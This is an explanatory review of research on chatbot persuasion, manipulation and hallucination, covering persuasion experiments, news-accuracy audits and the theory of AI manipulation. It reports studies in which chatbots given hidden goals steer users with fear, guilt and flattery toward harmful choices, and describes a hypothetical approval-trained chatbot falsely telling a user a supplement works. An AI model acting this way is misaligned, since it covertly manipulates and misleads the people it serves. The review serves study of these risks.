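Most efficacy experiments follow the same steps. A participant reads a statement about, say, high-speed rail and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random either to a treatment group, which talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement, or to a control group, which does something else. Everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the groups' final averages, usually with an adjustment for where people started:

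effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 40. If the treatment group finishes at 54 and the control group at 41, the effect is 13 percentage points. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed all 14 points to the chatbot, even though ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice.

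An effect of 13 points is an average shift along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way. The measurement also doesn't show whether people were rationally persuaded or manipulated.

*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, proposes a standard for judging whether chatbots improve people's opinions, which the size of a persuasive effect does not measure. It compares the changes that chatbots cause with the changes in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss a policy at length before giving their final view. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models, which substantially influenced their views. If chatbots push opinion the same way as careful discussion does, that is some reassurance, though people can also deliberate carefully and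 reach a bad conclusion.

### Early results

The first few years of experiments suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies used different scales, so each result was converted to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the AI's average effect and the human persuaders', divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a small correction for sample size. The pooled g was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so on average there was no detectable difference.

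That average combines very different experiments. About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the twelve results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations old, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. One of the seven studies only asked people how persuasive a message seemed, not whether it persuaded them. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several features together, conversations did much better than single messages, but twelve results are too few to settle that. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, though it is good evidence about short texts written by early models.

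Two larger studies from 2025 support the idea that conversation matters. In one, published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

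The other study, partly by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had more than 42,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 models. Simon reports an average shift of about 10 points. Conversations moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than single messages, depending on the model. Instructing a model to include many facts made it much more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the listener's attitudes and background made little difference. The small effect of tailoring is surprising after years of worry about the personal targeting that Cambridge Analytica advertised. The UK AISI points out that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

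### AI against expert persuaders

A skilled person with the same opportunity to talk is a harder test for AI than an advertisement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that test in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy and then had a typed conversation with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral.

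The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research on them. Another 87 participants were ordinary people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Both groups competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed for the same prizes and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

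| Human persuaders | Shift against the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of these estimates was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups.

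Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by giving 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours with the tool, they wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

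Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much bigger effect. In the first experiment, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. In the second experiment, one version of the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

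The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Eighteen canvassers and one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was over three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is better supported.

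### Why the AI won

The slower AI provides the best evidence about the cause. The limits on length and speed mostly reduced how much information it could deliver, to about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings fell furthest for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and only about half as far for how well they felt it understood them. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

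So the AI probably won because it could supply far more material in the time available, and there is little sign that it had special insight into the people it talked to. This is still an inference, because the experiment restricted length and speed together and doesn't show which mattered more, and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation.

It is also unclear why making more claims should persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little weight, or that a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

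The explanation matters for whether the AI's advantage counts as manipulation. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument for the first time has responded to a reason, while someone who gives way because the list of claims is so long has relied on a mental shortcut. An AI that exploits this shortcut is close to manipulating them, even if every claim is true. Most people can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so persuasion by volume may fall short of rational persuasion even without tricks or threats. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right, but the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

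### Counting manipulative tactics

Researchers have to examine the messages as well as their effects to detect manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues did both in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They tested one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

Participants gave an initial opinion, learned more about the subject and then gave a final one. In the policy studies, they supported or opposed a real proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. They could then act on their choice with their own bonus money, for instance by donating some of it to an invented campaign group.

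The study had three conditions. In the first, Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group saw no chatbot and instead turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

Because the one-sided cards can also persuade people, they are a stricter comparison than Hackenburg and colleagues' neutral chat. The effects measure what a conversation adds to biased reading material, so the two projects' results aren't directly comparable.

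To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search Gemini's replies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They did this only for the policy studies. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal.

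These rates are per reply, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. If the tactics were spread randomly across replies, about 84 per cent of five-reply conversations would include at least one when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and about 37 per cent when it was not. A fair number of users therefore probably encountered some manipulation even when Gemini was not instructed to manipulate.

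The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on a judging model. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a deliberately difficult set. Whether a sentence appeals to fear or merely describes a danger is often a matter of opinion. Still, the gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is probably too wide to be an artefact of the judging model.

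The table gives the efficacy results as percentages, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side to the chatbot or cards. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal only | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
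|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

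Gemini had its largest effects in finance, and its effects on policy views were smaller but clear. In health it did little better than the cards, and when given only a hidden goal it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, says that the model was least effective on health. This may be partly because the health cards were more effective. They were written as user reviews, which people may find more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the text in its instructions.

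Akbulut and colleagues also compared the three countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two, 22 showed a significant difference, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed none. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to act or give money, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Because these tests pooled the conditions, apparently including the cards, they show that people in different countries respond differently to one-sided information, but not that the AI itself was more effective in one country than in another.

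### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy studies, so those studies give the clearest comparison. Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies. But 49 per cent of opponents changed sides with those instructions and 46 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for strengthened beliefs and donations were almost identical with and without the instructions.

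One likely reason is that even when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, about 70 per cent of its replies contained none of the eight tactics. Most of the conversation was argument, and both versions of the model argued for one side. If persuasion depends mostly on the amount of information, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, adding some guilt or fear may not change much.

Some tactics may also backfire. When Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or do what it urged, whereas maligning outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more belief change. A combined total of these tactics would therefore be a poor predictor even if each had a strong effect. These correlations are weak evidence of cause, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

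In finance, however, instructions to manipulate significantly raised the share of people whose beliefs strengthened, from 42 to 49 per cent. In health, they raised the share who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent. The tactics may therefore matter more for some subjects than others, but this is hard to confirm without counts of tactics in those studies. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, such as how readily Gemini went beyond its script on health.

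A model's willingness to persuade and its ability to persuade need separate tests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree to argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results measure willingness only, and a model that complies may still fail to change anyone's mind.

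### Manipulation without misinformation

When Gemini had only a hidden goal, its instructions forbade misinformation and deception, but it still used manipulative tactics in nearly one in eleven replies. The most common tactics in all conditions were appeals to fear, maligning outsiders and appeals to guilt, none of which requires a false statement. For example, a chatbot with the goal of persuading someone to support facial recognition could describe a real murder in upsetting detail and suggest that anyone who objects doesn't care about the victim.

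The experiment shows that forbidding misinformation is not enough to prevent manipulation. Fact-checking would also miss some manipulation, since a reply can pass a fact-check and still use fear to keep someone from thinking. The judging model checked for tactics and not for factual errors, so some of Gemini's manipulative replies may also have contained false claims.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated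 them again.

All the chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. A neutral one tried to help the person. A manipulative one had the hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and scored 100 points if it succeeded. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. The chatbots also had a summary of each participant's personality.

In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral one (the paper's results section and abstract disagree). In the emotional problems, they switched in about 42 per cent of cases with the manipulative chatbots and 13 per cent with the neutral one. A hidden aim was enough to produce the increase, and adding a list of tactics made no difference to how many people switched. This fits Akbulut and colleagues'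 finding that explicit instructions to manipulate often add little.

Very little of this manipulation relied on invented facts. The chatbot with the list fabricated information in only 3.9 per cent of its replies on financial problems and 1.9 per cent on emotional ones. It much more often made people feel good, which it did in 30 per cent of financial and 46 per cent of emotional replies, or diverted their attention. At least three-quarters of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. On financial problems, 13 per cent of people who talked to the manipulative chatbot without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those who talked to the one with it. On emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent did with either chatbot.

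The study's choices were hypothetical, nobody could lose money, and the products had no brand names or reputations that might have made people wary. No chatbot argued openly for the harmful options, so the results show that a chatbot with a hidden aim can lead people to worse choices, but not that hiding the aim works better than arguing openly.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Linch's review for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, much lower than Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest. Linch considers the experiments contrived because they involve a single short session on a narrow task, and notes that the donations were fractions of a pound.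 AI persuasion also seems to have had less impact in the world than one would expect from a professional-level persuader, and Linch gives that impression more weight than the experiments.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people define persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, which none of the experiments test. An AI that beats a world champion in a typed argument could therefore still be bad at other kinds of persuasion, such as sales.

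Successful persuasion seldom leaves a trace, so the lack of visible impact is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Response rates are better evidence because a campaign can count them. According to Tadepalli, one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections found that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages, and only 10 to 20 per cent of them stayed engaged for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

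Low response rates greatly reduce the average effect across targeted voters. If everyone who replied to the campaign had shifted by 13.9 points, the AI's average in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, the average shift across all the voters the campaign targeted would be about a quarter of a point.

This is why Simon thinks the main limit on persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The model's text costs almost nothing, so presumably most of that money goes to reaching people.

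The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the first three experiments again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. The AI's remaining lead of about 1.5 points is small, though it could matter in a close contest. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which is weak evidence against the idea that its speed overwhelmed people, since opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster.

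Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies may understate how persuasive AI can be. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for persuasiveness. The same model had reached only the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated written arguments. The Reddit accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim. An ethics committee would normally forbid such lies, but a fraudster would readily use them. However, the forum's users had asked for arguments, so this experiment also did not test whether AI can get people's attention.

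Hackenburg and colleagues' participants didn't know that they were talking to an AI, but ordinary users usually do. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. People might argue harder about something they care about more than exercise, but the finding casts doubt on whether labelling chatbots as AI will protect users from persuasion.

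The difficulty of getting people's attention is a good reason to doubt that unsolicited messages from chatbots will change many votes, but it is much less reassuring about chatbots that people choose to consult. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week. Someone who asks one about their savings is already giving it their attention, and may do so many times a week.

The experiments don't establish how much those everyday conversations influence people, because the persuasive chatbots had instructions to take a side, and an ordinary assistant usually has none. The neutral chatbot in Sabour and colleagues' study, whose task was to help, is closer to an ordinary assistant. After talking to it, people still switched to a harmful option in at least 28 per cent of the financial cases. The study had no group that reconsidered without talking to a chatbot, so some of them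 might have switched anyway. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may also have played a part, in which case it steered people towards worse choices without instructions to do so.

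## Misinformation: false output without a deceiver

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. The usual cause is hallucination, in which a language model confidently states a plausible falsehood, such as a wrong tax deadline or an invented drug interaction. How companies train and test their models affects how common these falsehoods are.

### Why language models state falsehoods

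Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such errors to both stages of language model training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns which strings of words are likely. Weidinger and colleagues warned that this could produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it does. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a judge who receives a mixture of true statements and plausible errors, half of each, and has to say which is which. A language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement and the judge can accept those above a certain threshold. A model that rarely produced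 errors would therefore make a good judge. So for any kind of fact that nobody could judge well, the model must produce errors. The exact result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit its training text, and it is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the judge can only guess at random, so its error rate is a half and the model's is close to 100 per cent. A related result covers facts that the text mentions only once. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

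These results describe a model fresh from pretraining. The second stage, post-training, turns it into a useful assistant and could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think post-training often fails to do this because of how the industry scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly can therefore expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score better. Kalai and colleagues want new scoring for the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

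This second argument is less certain than the proof. It shows that companies have a motive to train models that guess, but a company willing to lose a few places in the rankings can train its own models by other rules. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which could do this.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The broadest measurement is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant not in its source.

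They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, though an answer could have a significant problem without being false. The most common problem was sourcing (31 per cent), as when an assistant cited a page that did not support its claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 per cent of answers, and 14 per cent lacked important context. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 per cent.

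The design may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do. The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for an audience. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to the amount of misinformation than the 45 per cent figure.

Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found other significant problems in 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants struggled most with stories that were changing quickly or involved contested opinions. Many of these errors probably came from outdated or badly chosen sources, which is a different problem from the guesses about rare facts that Kalai and colleagues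 analyse.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent. Refusals also fell over the same period, from 3 per cent of questions to 0.5 per cent, as one would expect if companies reward answers over admissions of ignorance.

The figures are old, since they describe free products from mid-2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July 2026. More recent tests are narrower, and their results are mixed. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots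 beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the error. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles about the claims, so a published correction doesn't always fix the answer. Neither test measures how often chatbots are wrong in general, because both used claims that someone had already identified as false. A chatbot may do well on famous propaganda but badly on new rumours.

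### How a wrong answer becomes a false belief

A wrong answer does little harm if the user checks it, but many users don't. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

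More people are also using chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 10 per cent of people now do so, up three points in a year, and the figure for people under 35 is 16 per cent (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). An Ofcom survey found that one in five people in Britain use AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

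The form of the answers probably encourages this trust. Someone who half remembers a date will usually say "some time in autumn", but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model's guess tends to be as specific as "September 30". People normally take such precision as a sign of knowledge. A citation has a similar effect, even if it is wrong. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated jokes from a Radio France comedy segment as fact, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. A reader who trusted Radio France would have had good reason to believe the answer, and would have had to follow the link to find the problem.

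If the reader then posts the claim online, a chatbot that searches the web may cite the post as a source, or a developer may include it in the training text for a later model. The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes error-free training text, and they expect higher error rates from real text, which contains mistakes. It is hard to say how often a chatbot's errors return this way, because a web page seldom shows who or what first wrote a false sentence.

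People passed on each other's mistakes in the same way long before chatbots. Fallis describes how the satirical newspaper *The Onion* made up a poll in which rural white Americans preferred the Iranian president to Barack Obama, and Iran's state news agency reported it as real. The joke was obvious in *The Onion* but not in the agency's report. Chatbots spread such mistakes faster and more widely, and they often remove the context that might have helped a reader recognise the joke.

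### When persuasion produces misinformation

In the examples so far, nobody was trying to influence the user. But a chatbot may also produce more falsehoods when someone wants it to persuade people without wanting it to lie. The evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the British study of 19 models that found conversations more persuasive than single messages. It included three experiments with 76,977 adults, including the control groups. The models argued for 707 political positions. In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The simplest was an instruction to be as persuasive as it could.

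They then checked the accuracy of what the models had said. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. That is close enough to trust the averages, but not every individual score. All 198 messages came from the same model, so the checking may have been less reliable for the others.

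Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But several of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 against the simplest instruction | −10 to −16 against other instructions, in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
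| Selecting the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The first row is the most surprising, because the instruction asked for high-quality facts. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 500 conversations with the strongest predicted effects, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. The averages were under six claims and 16 per cent. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

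The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They conclude that the false claims are more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. The later experiments with elite debaters also suggest that volume matters more than accuracy.

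A political campaign can therefore get misinformation without asking for it. If its manager tells a chatbot to win people over with plenty of evidence, the chatbot makes more claims. It probably uses the well-documented facts first and then turns to rarer ones, about which models tend to guess. The listener can't check every claim, and the false ones seem to help the argument as much as the true ones. If the campaign measures only how many people change their minds, it has no reason to notice the errors. This explanation of why accuracy falls is an inference from the two papers, and neither tests it directly.

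The third row of the table shows how the same thing can happen automatically. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the listener's mind most. The score measured only predicted belief change, so a false reply could be chosen as easily as a true one.

This trade-off is not inevitable. Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer could also select replies for accuracy as well as persuasion, which this study did not try. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But greater capability doesn't guarantee fewer errors, since GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of the much older GPT-3.5.

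### Whose intent counts

The campaign manager wants to change votes but doesn't particularly want anyone to believe something false, so the chatbot's false claims are misinformation by the intent test. But it would be odd to treat the manager like the editor who got Dewey's result wrong, because the editor was trying to report the truth. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, which is close to Klenk's idea of careless influence. On that view, the manager may be manipulating voters even though the false claims are misinformation.

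The case is harder when no person aims to mislead and the pressure to do so comes from training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it, and describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's output, through a change in the person, to the system's reward. For example, a video site's recommendation system has this incentive if it is rewarded for viewing time and can make people watch longer by changing what they like. But a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and it may manipulate someone by chance without having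 one.

Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. In their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't assume that the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. Under a stricter definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own model of the world and its own goals. That is difficult to apply to a language model because we can't inspect its goals or its model of the world, if it has them. Another approach is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

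Like Susser and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, although Janice's father manipulated her openly. To assess harm, they consider comparing how well off the person is with how well off they would have been without the system's action. It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, since people's opinions change anyway, and whether a given change is bad for them is often a political question.

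Fallis offers another way to handle cases without an intention to deceive. He defines disinformation by its function, so misleading information can count as disinformation if it regularly benefits its source. In his clearest examples, some birds and squirrels give false alarm calls that make others of their species run away and leave their food behind. The caller doesn't intend to create a false belief, and probably has no concept of one. But it gets the food, so it keeps making the call.

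### A chatbot trained to win approval

Developers train many chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more likely to give the kind of answer people rate highly. Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives a model an incentive to obtain approval by any available means. For example, they say models may sound authoritative when they are wrong because an authoritative tone fools the raters.

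A user who has spent a lot of money on a food supplement might ask a chatbot with this kind of training whether the supplement works. It doesn't, but the chatbot says it does, and the user is pleased and rates the answer highly.

On Carroll and colleagues' account, the incentive is clearly present because the reward depends on the user's reaction. The influence is also covert if the user doesn't know how ratings shaped the answer. It would also meet the more recent definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. The user is harmed if they keep buying the supplement or put off seeing a doctor.

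The chatbot's intent is uncertain, but a simple experiment would help clarify it. The researchers could ask the same question as a hopeful customer and then as a sceptical one. If the chatbot tells both that the supplement works, it has probably just got the fact wrong. If it tells the hopeful customer that the supplement works and the sceptical one that it doesn't, its answer depends on what the person wants to hear. That would be evidence of a systematic pattern but not proof of planning, because the model might be imitating how people in its training text agree with each other.

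Even a systematic pattern would not settle whether the chatbot had *deceived* anyone. Most definitions of deception, including Carroll and colleagues', require the deceiver to believe that the statement is false. (The EU's Code of Practice for AI companies avoids this problem by leaving intent out of its definition.) It is unclear what a language model believes, but Kalai and colleagues cite research that could detect whether a model's internal activity carries information about the accuracy of its answers. If that activity indicated that the claim about the supplement was false, the answer would be much less plausible as a mere mistake.

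Fallis's account doesn't require an intention to mislead. Whether the answer is disinformation depends on why it became common. If raters approved of similar answers because they believed them, training rewarded the model for misleading people, much as the food rewards the squirrel. The answer is then disinformation, even though nobody at the company meant to mislead and the model may not have intentions. If the raters knew the answers were false but liked their warm tone, the reward didn't depend on misleading anyone. Fallis makes the same distinction for *The Onion*, which gains readers because they find its stories funny, not because they believe them.

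The same reasoning suggests that the hallucinations Kalai and colleagues describe are still misinformation on Fallis's account. The tests that encourage guessing have an answer key, so a wrong guess deceives no one and scores nothing. Training rewards guessing because some guesses are right. But a rater without an answer key can approve of a convincing falsehood as much as the truth. Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, and it may be impossible to tell which one produced a particular false answer.

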